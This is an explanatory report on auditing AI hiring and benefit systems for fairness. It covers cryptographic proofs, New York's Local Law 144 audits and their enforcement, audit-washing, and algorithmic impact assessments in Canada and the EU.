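One proposal for making a dishonest provider easier to catch is to hide which cases the audit uses. The provider answers a much larger pool of cases and commits to its answers. The auditor then looks up only the audit cases, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. A dishonest provider would have to alter many more answers to be confident of changing the result, so the check cases would be more likely to expose it. The method works with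 any model and adds little computation, but it requires a regulator who can make the provider take part.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of fairness works

A provider that refuses to show anyone its model can still use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor of a fairness result. For a hiring model, the parts could be:

| | Content |
|---|---|
| Committed | The model's parameters, before the auditor chooses the test cases |
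| Known to both sides | The test applications, each applicant's group, the formula for the gap and the limit, say 0.05 |
| Proved | The committed model, run on these applications, has a gap of at most 0.05 |
| Hidden | The parameters and each applicant's score |

In one common type of proof, the provider breaks the calculation down into additions and multiplications and encodes them in polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two of these polynomials are identical exactly when every step is right. The provider must commit to the polynomials before the auditor picks a point at random from about 2⁶⁴ possibilities, so it cannot adjust them to suit that point. The auditor then checks whether the two polynomials have the same value there. Two different polynomials of degree one million can have the same value at no more than a million points, so a false calculation would have less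 than a one in a trillion chance of passing. Random numbers mixed into the values keep the parameters secret.

The main obstacle is computing time. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) proved the gap of a mortgage-decision model on real US applications from 2022, in 32 batches. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) handled a far larger model because its proof never runs the model on individual applicants. It uses only the model's parameters and summary statistics, such as the average difference between men and women on each feature.

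| Work | Model or data | What it proves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franzese and colleagues | 42.5 million parameters | The gap in real decisions | About 10 seconds per decision, an estimated 115 days in total |
| Zhang and colleagues | Logistic regression, 38 features | An upper limit on the gap | 3 milliseconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | 47 million parameters | An upper limit on the gap | 343 seconds on a laptop |
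| Uddin and colleagues | 32,768 mortgage applications | The gap on those applications | 32 proofs at under 4 seconds each |

*FairZK* proves an upper limit on the gap between two selection rates, but the limit was above 1 in every test, and such a gap can never be more than 1. One logistic regression had an actual gap of 0.048 and a proved limit of 1.17. A neural network with a gap of 0.087 had a limit of about 2,022. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design, since in their tests a lower score went with a smaller gap. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a "proven fairness score" of this type without having ruled out any amount of unfairness.

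Large language models are still too big for routine use of these proofs. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needed 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 1,000 test applications would take more than ten days. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends secure hardware instead. The model runs in a sealed part of a processor, and the processor signs a statement of what it ran. This is much faster, but Uddin and colleagues point out that the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and that researchers have found serious weaknesses in such hardware.

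### What the proof leaves open

A proof shows that the provider did the arithmetic correctly on certain data, but not that these were the right data. If the file labels 100 Black applicants as White, the provider can still prove that it correctly calculated the gap between the two groups from those wrong labels.

The mortgage records used by Uddin and colleagues contained placeholder codes, numbers that stand for something other than a real value. The model treated one of these codes as an extreme value, which distorted the gap. They noticed the error because it also made a proof fail, and they published the cleaning rules they then adopted. A less obvious error could have produced a valid proof of a misleading figure.

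They also chose their records with a published random string, so that a bank could not pick favourable ones. A stronger version, in which the proof itself shows that the bank drew the sample correctly from public randomness, exists only as a design, as does a separate commitment to the model's parameters.

Even with the right data, the proof covers only one model on one set of cases. The auditor still has to check that the employer uses this model on real applicants, for example with the receipts in *OATH*. For most hiring models, a supervised test in a secure room is simpler and also lets the auditor look at the data. A proof is more useful when many outsiders want to verify a result, or when the provider will not give anyone access to the model.

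### Why flexible models are harder to audit

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, studied what an audit can guarantee if the provider may change its model afterwards. They assume that the auditor knows which group each person belongs to and what type of model the provider uses, such as a decision tree. The provider answers honestly during the audit and can later switch only to a model of the same type that gives the same answers on the cases the auditor asked about.

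If that type of model can fit any pattern of answers, an auditor can't infer anything about other cases from the answer to one. Suppose the auditor tests 10% of all cases in each group. The provider can change its decisions on the remaining 90%, so each group's selection rate can vary by 0.9. The difference between the two rates can then vary by 1.8, out of a full range of 2 (from −1 to +1). Under these assumptions, no way of choosing cases gives a better guarantee than a random sample with the same number from each group.

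The researchers then tested four types of model on three datasets. On the two larger datasets, the provider had little room to change the model if it was linear or a simple neural network, but could have more if it was tree-based. On the smallest dataset, which covered 395 students, even simple models were hard to audit because they could fit almost any set of answers to so few cases.

A large enough random sample still accurately measures the current model, even if that model is tree-based, as models for tabular data often are. The theorem applies when the provider is free to swap models, so the more flexible the model is, the more an auditor needs a commitment and later checks against the log.

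### Repeating the audit after updates

A full audit can take months, and a provider may have good reasons to update its model before the audit is finished. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose that the provider describe in advance the models it might switch to. The auditor then works out which of them would have the same gap as the current model. For example, a provider considering three new cut-offs could learn which ones it can adopt without changing the audited result.

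Ajarra and Basu prove that this is possible for any finite list of models, given enough cases, but not for some infinite families. The guarantee also assumes that the applicants stay the same. Two models with the same gap may reject different people, so an update that is safe by this standard could still newly disadvantage women with career breaks.

When the hash changes, the auditor can first run both versions on the same applications and examine the applicants whose results differ. The auditor can then use a fresh sample to check whether the gap has changed, since reusing the old test set would be risky if the provider has seen it.

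The auditor also needs to check the log when the model stays the same, because the applicants may have changed. But frequent checks produce false alarms. Even if the groups always have equal chances, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46). Lowering the threshold for each test to about 0.4% keeps the chance of a false alarm during the year near 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect.

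### Signs of an unreliable audit report

Some of these have innocent explanations, but a reader should ask for the explanation before relying on the result.

- The report names a product but no model version, or the provider has updated the model since the test.
- The auditee chose the test cases, or had them before it fixed the model.
- The report does not say how many records the auditee left out, or why.
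- All the answers came through a special audit channel, and nobody compared them with results that ordinary users received.
- The test data contain far fewer people from some group, or with some feature such as a career break, than the real applicants do.
- The result is just inside the limit, and a handful of different answers would have reversed it.
- The report cites a cryptographic proof without explaining where the data came from or what quantity the provider proved.
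- The auditee limited the questions, withheld the main model or could remove information from the report, as in the outside investigation at OpenAI that Goyal and colleagues describe.

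## What happened when audits became compulsory

New York City has required some employers to publish audits of their hiring software since July 2023. Researchers and state officials have examined the published reports, many of which have the faults listed above.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. It covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess people for jobs or promotions in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties:

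- An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year.
- The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website.
- The employer must tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses, and that they can ask for a different process.

The employer can refuse that request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to offer an alternative.

If the tool makes yes-or-no recommendations, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If it produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. The median count can miss a gap at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the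 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the selection rates are 0.14 for men and 0.06 for women, and the ratio is 0.43.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.43 has complied once it posts the figure, and it can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it. Because the law states no expectation for the tool to meet, it requires only a measurement, not an audit in Birhane and colleagues' sense.

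### What employers decide for themselves

Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same model and only one of them need an audit, because of weights that applicants cannot see. An employer that gives the model's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each needs an audit. An employer that gives the score 30% and the interview 40% doesn't.

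The duties fall on employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors, who hold the model and the training data. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor can leave out some periods of historical data if the report discloses this.

The auditor can also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city wanted to avoid misleading figures from tiny samples, but it set the limit as a percentage rather than a number of people. In a pool of a million applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 19,000, which is more than enough to measure.

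The city can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the law.

### The search for published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The search was hard even for trained students, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports turned out to be audit reports.

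The search found no audit for about 95% of these employers, but that does not prove they broke the law. An employer with no audit online may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses one. It may still be looking for an auditor, may be keeping its audit private, or may have posted it somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

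The audits that employers published looked good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in thirteen distinct reports were below 0.8. Employers may have withheld audits with worse results. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the search began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

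An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it, because a published ratio can help anyone who sues. The penalty for a single violation that lasts all year is at most $1,500 × 365 = $547,500. If the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost is $5,475, which may be less than the price of the audit.

The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little information about warehouse or restaurant jobs. Wright and colleagues also see some good in the law because it makes employers measure what their tools do. One employer told them it had chosen not to use such tools for New York jobs. Nobody knows whether that made its hiring fairer, because the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

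### What 116 audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Collecting them took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no public list and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

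At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The earlier study's figure, nine low ratios out of 386 (2.3%), counts individual ratios rather than audits. Its reports had about 30 ratios each, so if low ratios are scattered at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one (1 − 0.977³⁰ = 0.50). All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women.

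Missing demographic data made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The researchers calculated limits for each ratio, as in the earlier example of 400 applicants. If everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers consider that assumption unlikely. When they instead spread the missing people across groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure was 28%. Auditors must report how many people they left out, but they don't have to report how many of those people the tool selected. That number would narrow the range.

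Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. The law lets an auditor pool records from different jobs and from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling can hide a gap in a single job, as it did in the pymetrics data. Readers often could not tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to include results from the same analyses. An applicant rejected by JetBlue would learn little from such a report about how JetBlue treats applicants.

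Auditors can use test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors generated fake scores with a random number function. In a large sample, such scores give every group nearly the same result whatever the tool does, so those audits did not test the tool. Another audit used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group.

More than half of the audits also contained a plainer mistake, an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group, as the law requires. But Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of the problems to breaches of the law. Some of these researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on these issues, but they have published their data and code for others to check.

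### Seventeen potential violations instead of one

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination. She said it had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed, and had received few complaints since then (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

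In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work that suggests one reason for the lack of complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and according to DLA Piper, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

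The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. One company can account for several violations. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. It had also taken the 32 names from lists compiled at Cornell and the ACLU of companies that had published audits, so its review could not catch an employer that had published nothing.

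The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and more technical advice. It declined to study why complaints are rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers fear enforcement. DCI also carried out the audits with the repeated HireVue results. But DLA Piper gives the same figures for the two reviews.

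The city has since changed its leadership. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among his priorities. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described his AI strategy as emphasising the enforcement of existing laws. More staff should help the department find bad audits, but under the present law employers will still judge first whether their tools are covered, and the department cannot penalise anyone for a low ratio. Penalties against employers that posted nothing would be a better sign of change than penalties for faulty reports, because to impose them the department would have to examine how those employers use their tools.

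### DNA software and a standard that was too vague

A more detailed standard does not guarantee a useful audit either. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studies how US forensic laboratories test the software they use to analyse mixed DNA samples. An analyst enters data from a crime scene sample and a suspect. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect's DNA is in the sample, divided by the probability of the evidence if it is not.

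A laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases, partly to establish which samples it can handle, for instance how many people's DNA a mixture can contain. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

ASB 018, a standard from 2020, sets out how to do this testing. Jin and colleagues compared it with five laboratories' public reports and concluded that all five could count as compliant. Yet none of the laboratories had used the errors it found to set limits on the software's use, although setting such limits is one of the standard's aims. The tests also concentrated on the software, although the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample can greatly affect the result. The reports left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims.

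Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard. A laboratory that has to "address" or "consider" something can comply with little or no testing. Yet one federal judge has already counted compliance with standards in favour of admitting such evidence. Five reports are a small sample, and the laboratories may have run tests they did not write up, but a defendant's expert cannot check unreported tests.

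Rule-makers for hiring audits could make the same mistake by requiring auditors to "consider missing data", which an auditor can do in one sentence. A requirement to publish the selection rate of applicants whose race is unknown is harder to evade, because readers can see at once whether the auditor has met it.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using an inadequate audit to make a system look trustworthy. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor who wrote that an audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", although the audit's public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published report in which that auditor had failed anyone.

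The public can also be misled about what a law requires. When Local Law 144 took effect, journalists reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. An applicant who believed this might have taken a posted audit as proof that the software was unbiased.

In New York, the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have no financial stake in the company or the outcome, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A client who dislikes one auditor's methods can hire another, which Gerchick and colleagues call "opinion shopping".

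The threat of a lawsuit also gives auditors a reason to favour their clients. A client can sue its auditor for breaking their contract, for example by revealing confidential data. Rejected applicants have no contract with the auditor. New York courts have long limited accountants' liability for carelessness towards people who were not their clients, and they may treat auditors of algorithms the same way. Uninvited auditors have no client to please, but the company they test may sue them.

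### Whether a low ratio still matters in law

Employers' fear of publishing a low ratio comes from disparate-impact law, under which a hiring practice can be illegal because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended them. The US Supreme Court adopted this principle in 1971 in Griggs v. Duke Power. The company had required high school diplomas and test scores that kept Black workers out of better jobs, and had not shown that either requirement was related to the work. Congress wrote the principle into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so it would remain law even if the four-fifths rule were withdrawn.

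Federal agencies have nevertheless largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close its open disparate-impact complaints. The June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines does not bind the courts, where applicants can still sue.

Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws on AI in employment that do not require audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, describe the Illinois law, in force since January 2026, which forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but leaves out the audit. Employers there will have to tell applicants about the AI tool, and courts will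 be able to take an employer's testing for bias into account.

A published ratio of 0.7 is therefore unlikely to prompt a federal investigation now. A rejected applicant could still use it in court, and New York City's Commission on Human Rights could use it to enforce the city's discrimination law. Publishing is slightly less risky for employers than it was in 2023, but they also have less reason to fix the problems an audit finds.

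### Four proposed remedies

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of auditors | An accrediting body could suspend an auditor who tested random scores | The employer still chooses and pays |
| A public registry of audits | Anyone could find the audits and see which were late or altered | Errors inside the reports |
| Auditors assigned by the regulator | A lenient auditor would not get more work from a grateful client | Poor data and limited access |
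| Legal protection for researchers | Outsiders could test tools without permission | They would still lack employers' records |

A registry would be the easiest reform to set up. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register a compliant audit before they use a tool, and to keep old reports online. This would solve null compliance only if the city also closed the gap in the law's scope. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that gives applicants a simplified score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. An employer that used such a system and was missing from the registry would then clearly be breaking the law.

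How much accreditation improves audits depends on the standard auditors must meet. If New York had accredited auditors in 2023 and required only that they follow the rules, most of the weak audits would still have met the requirement.

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, it is hard to isolate the effect of assigning auditors. Chimney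 emissions are also easier to remeasure than a hiring process, but a regulator could recheck a sample of hiring audits using the same records.

Researchers who test systems without permission already have some protection. Wilson and Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, were among a group of researchers who planned to use fake profiles to study discrimination on hiring sites. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking a site's terms of service in this way was not a crime under the federal anti-hacking law. A company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract, so they would need a statute to protect them from this.

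### Objections on cost and secrecy

The New York department said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Assigning auditors would add to its work, because officials would have to select them, collect the fees and check their results. Employers also reasonably object to paying for an audit that covers too few applicants to show anything. Small employers could sensibly pool their records and share the cost. But once an auditor has pooled the records, publishing a separate table for each job and each large employer costs little more, because the main expense is obtaining the records and finding out applicants' race.

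The table of selection rates that New York requires reveals almost nothing about how a model works, although vendors worry that audits will expose their models. If an auditor also needs to test the model, the vendor can use the safeguards described earlier, such as keeping the model on its own servers.

The fear of lawsuits is a more serious objection to publication. If a legislature barred the use of published audits against employers in court, more employers would probably publish them, but applicants harmed by the tools would lose some of their best evidence. Under Connecticut's compromise, an employer that tests for bias may get credit for it but does not become immune.

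### Six AI companies and their outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The promise is part of the voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

These audits will cover AI safety in general, but they could run into the same problems as New York's. The companies will hire their own auditors. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so an auditor may have to sign a contract before knowing what to measure the company against. Until those standards appear, the contract is the best place to secure the auditor's access to models and records, and the right to publish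 a bad result without the company's approval.

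## Assessing social impact before deployment

An impact assessment is made before the decision to deploy a tool, and is supposed to prevent bad purchases that an audit might not. An employer in New York, for example, can publish a flawless audit of a tool it should never have bought.

### What the method borrows

US federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements since 1970. Before an agency builds a dam, it studies the likely effects, takes comments from the public and compares the project with alternatives, including building nothing. The duty is purely procedural. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency can still go ahead once it has properly described the damage.

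Human-rights assessment offers a way to rank harms by severity. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people suffer it and whether anyone can put it right. Good done elsewhere does not offset a harm, so a company that wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud can't excuse itself by pointing to the money it saved on other claims.

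*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, adapted these methods for public agencies. Before acquiring a system, an agency would disclose its purpose and reach, assess its likely effects on the communities concerned, and plan how outside researchers could examine it once it was running. The public could comment, and could challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court. The agency would renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

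The agency would also have to publish its definition of an "automated decision system". If the definition is too broad, officials will have to assess tools as simple as spell-checkers, but a definition that covers only software leaves out the judge who reads a risk score and decides how to use it.

Reisman and colleagues wanted the duty to assess a system's impact to apply however an agency obtained the system. A rule that covered only purchases would have missed the software that Palantir, a data analysis company, gave to the New Orleans police for free. Because the software was free, the arrangement was less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the contract lapse after journalists revealed it.

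### Purpose, alternatives and the people affected

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 50,000 households, 10,000 of them headed by single parents. Its investigators can check 2,000 claims a year, which they pick at random. About 3% of claims, or 1,500, are overpaid. A vendor offers a model that ranks claims by how likely they are to be overpaid, so that investigators can start at the top.

The assessment starts with the purpose, because its wording affects which alternatives the city considers. There are few alternatives to the model if the purpose is "to catch fraud", but if it is "to reduce overpayments", the city can also consider a simpler form, a match against tax records, or a text message that reminds people to report a new job. A reminder that prevented a fifth of overpayments would stop 300 without investigating anybody. The city should also describe what happens if it changes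 nothing.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out a questionnaire for federal departments that includes both points. The questionnaire asks whether the department considered non-automated processes, and what would happen if the system were not deployed. But the listed answers to the second question are all negative consequences, such as higher costs or slower service, so an official who thinks nobody would be worse off has to tick "Other".

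Next, the city lists the people affected, starting with the households it investigates and their children and landlords. Some eligible people may stop claiming because they hear about the investigations. Investigators may lose discretion, or start to assume that everyone they are sent to investigate is guilty. For each group, the city notes who might fare worse than average, such as people with irregular wages or little English.

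### Consulting affected people

Officials who know the rules of a benefit can learn from claimants what an investigation is like. If the city describes a realistic case, such as a letter demanding three months of bank statements within ten days, a parent who works shifts for two agencies can explain why the deadline is impossible. A general question about "attitudes to AI" would not reveal this problem.

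The city should hold these conversations before it signs a contract, when changes are still inexpensive and it can walk away. It needs to reach people it has wrongly investigated, as well as the organisations that usually attend meetings. That generally means paying people for their time, providing interpreters and having someone independent run the session, since claimants may hesitate to criticise the office that pays their rent.

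Twelve claimants can identify harms that the city had overlooked, but they can't show how common those harms are among 50,000 households. The city still needs a survey or a trial to estimate that.

Consultation can also be a formality. A reader can test for this by checking whether the city had bought the model before consulting anyone, and whether a record shows what the city changed in response to each concern or why it refused to. On Canada's form, a department reports at which stage of the project it consulted people, whether it consulted the people the system will affect most or harm, and how it dealt with what they said. It may answer that it did not consult this group, as long as it explains why.

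The proposal by Reisman and colleagues would give affected people more power by letting them challenge the assessment itself. In Santa Clara County, California, elected supervisors must approve new surveillance technology before officials use it. Both arrangements make it harder for an agency to collect objections and ignore them, though neither gives claimants a veto.

### Describing the harms and bringing in test results

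The vendor expects one in five flagged claims to be overpaid. Of the 2,000 households flagged each year, 1,600 will therefore have received the right amount. Claimants have told the city that it often suspends payments during an investigation. The city's first estimates might look like this:

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary investigation | 1,600 households a year | Moderate | Mostly ends when the case closes |
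| Rent arrears after a suspension | 160 households a year | High | Back pay clears the debt |
| Eviction after a suspension | 16 households a year | Very high | Seldom reversible |
| Eligible people stop claiming | Unknown | High | Reversible only if someone finds them |

A common shortcut is to score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) then gets the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 5), so they look equally urgent. The UN principles give priority to the most severe harms and to those that would become irreversible if the response were delayed, which puts eviction at the top. The unknown figure should stay in the table, since leaving it out would treat it as zero.

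The city then runs a trial. Investigators check the 2,000 claims the model ranks highest and another 2,000 chosen at random, without suspending anyone's payments.

| | Random checks | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments found | 60 | 400 |
| Correctly paid households investigated | 1,940 | 1,600 |
| Correctly paid single parents investigated | 388 | 680 |
| Share of all single parents investigated | 4% | 8% |
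| Share of all other households investigated | 4% | 3% |

Compared with random checks, the model finds far more overpayments and selects fewer correctly paid households for investigation. However, it selects 75% more correctly paid single parents. Of the single parents it selects, 15% were overpaid, compared with 23% of the other households it selects, which suggests that it overestimates how strongly some features of single parents' claims indicate overpayment.

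The four-fifths rule would not catch this. The favourable outcome here is not being investigated, which is the case for 92% of single parents and 97% of other households. The impact ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.97 = 0.95, even though single parents are 2.7 times as likely to face an investigation. When a system burdens a small share of people, an assessor should compare the rates at which groups receive the burden.

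### Mitigations, stopping conditions and the decision

The city can remove the most serious harm without changing the model by continuing to pay people until an investigator reaches a finding. It can also add some randomly chosen claims to the investigators' lists without marking them. Investigators then have less reason to presume guilt, and the city can continually compare the model's selections with random ones.

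Stopping conditions work best as numbers that the city fixes before it sees the results. It might decide not to launch the model, or to suspend it after launch, if any of these occurs:

- The model flags one group more than 1.5 times as often as everyone else.
- Fewer than 10% of flagged claims turn out to be overpaid.
- Appeals overturn more than one finding in twenty.

No calculation produces these limits, so the city has to defend them. It should set a minimum number of cases for each, so that chance variation doesn't lead it to stop using the model, and name an official with the authority to switch the model off. It also needs a way to work without the model, or that official will hesitate to switch it off.

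The trial result of 2.7 is above the limit of 1.5, so the city should not launch this version. It can ask the vendor for a revised model and repeat the trial, or try the reminders and tax records first. Either way, it publishes the assessment and the reasons for its decision. It may have to withhold the exact features that trigger a flag, because fraudsters could use them, but it can publish the rates for each group, which would not help fraudsters.

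If the city later launches a revised version, it sets a date to review the assessment and also reviews it whenever the model or the benefit rules change. The reviewer compares the forecasts with what happened, including the number of evictions.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for new systems since April 2020. The government directive that requires this applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a federal version of the fraud model would need an assessment. The Canada Revenue Agency, which pays child benefits, is exempt.

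The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The department fills in the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and publishes the final results. The score works like this:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
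2. Add up the mitigation points. If they come to at least 80% of the maximum, deduct 15% of the raw score. Otherwise, deduct nothing.
3. Express the result as a percentage and read off the impact level.

The level determines what the department must do. The main differences in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* were these:

| Level | Score | Outside experts | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
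|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept all these differences except that an assistant deputy minister would approve systems at levels I and II.

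Suppose the fraud model has a raw score of 56%, which is level III. With at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, its score becomes

56% × (1 − 0.15) = 47.6%

and it drops to level II. Under the rules in the table, the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision, or the deputy head's approval. The mitigation points might come from good measures, such as an audit trail or a log of overruled recommendations. But the department could then drop human decision-making, which is arguably a stronger protection than either.

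The deduction makes a difference only near the boundaries between levels:

| Raw score | Level without the deduction | Level with it |
|---|---|---|
| 26–29% | II | I |
| 51–58% | III | II |
| 76–88% | IV | III |

A reasonable argument for the deduction is that it rewards departments for protecting people, which makes their systems less dangerous. But a project gets the full deduction with 62 mitigation points and no deduction with 61, so a department just short of the threshold has a strong reason to look for the easiest remaining point. At the design stage, promises can earn points because many of the mitigation questions ask what the department will do. The department has to answer again before launch, when the questions ask what it has done.

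Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 points, so a department could earn the other 67 (87%) and qualify for the deduction without consulting anyone. Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because it earns the fewest points. But on risk questions, a department that does not know how badly an error could hurt claimants would get a lower score than one that had found out, which makes its system look safer.

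An outside expert may catch such mistakes. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first checks the department's answers and confirms the level, and continues only after the department has dealt with any discrepancy. But level I projects need no review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at level I also loses the reviewer, who is the person most likely to notice the error.

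No score blocks a system, because the Treasury Board can approve even one that scores 100%. The reviewer's report goes to a senior official "for consideration".

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). The city with the fraud model would have to comply, but an ordinary private employer that screens applicants would not. The duty starts in December 2027, along with the rules for high-risk systems.

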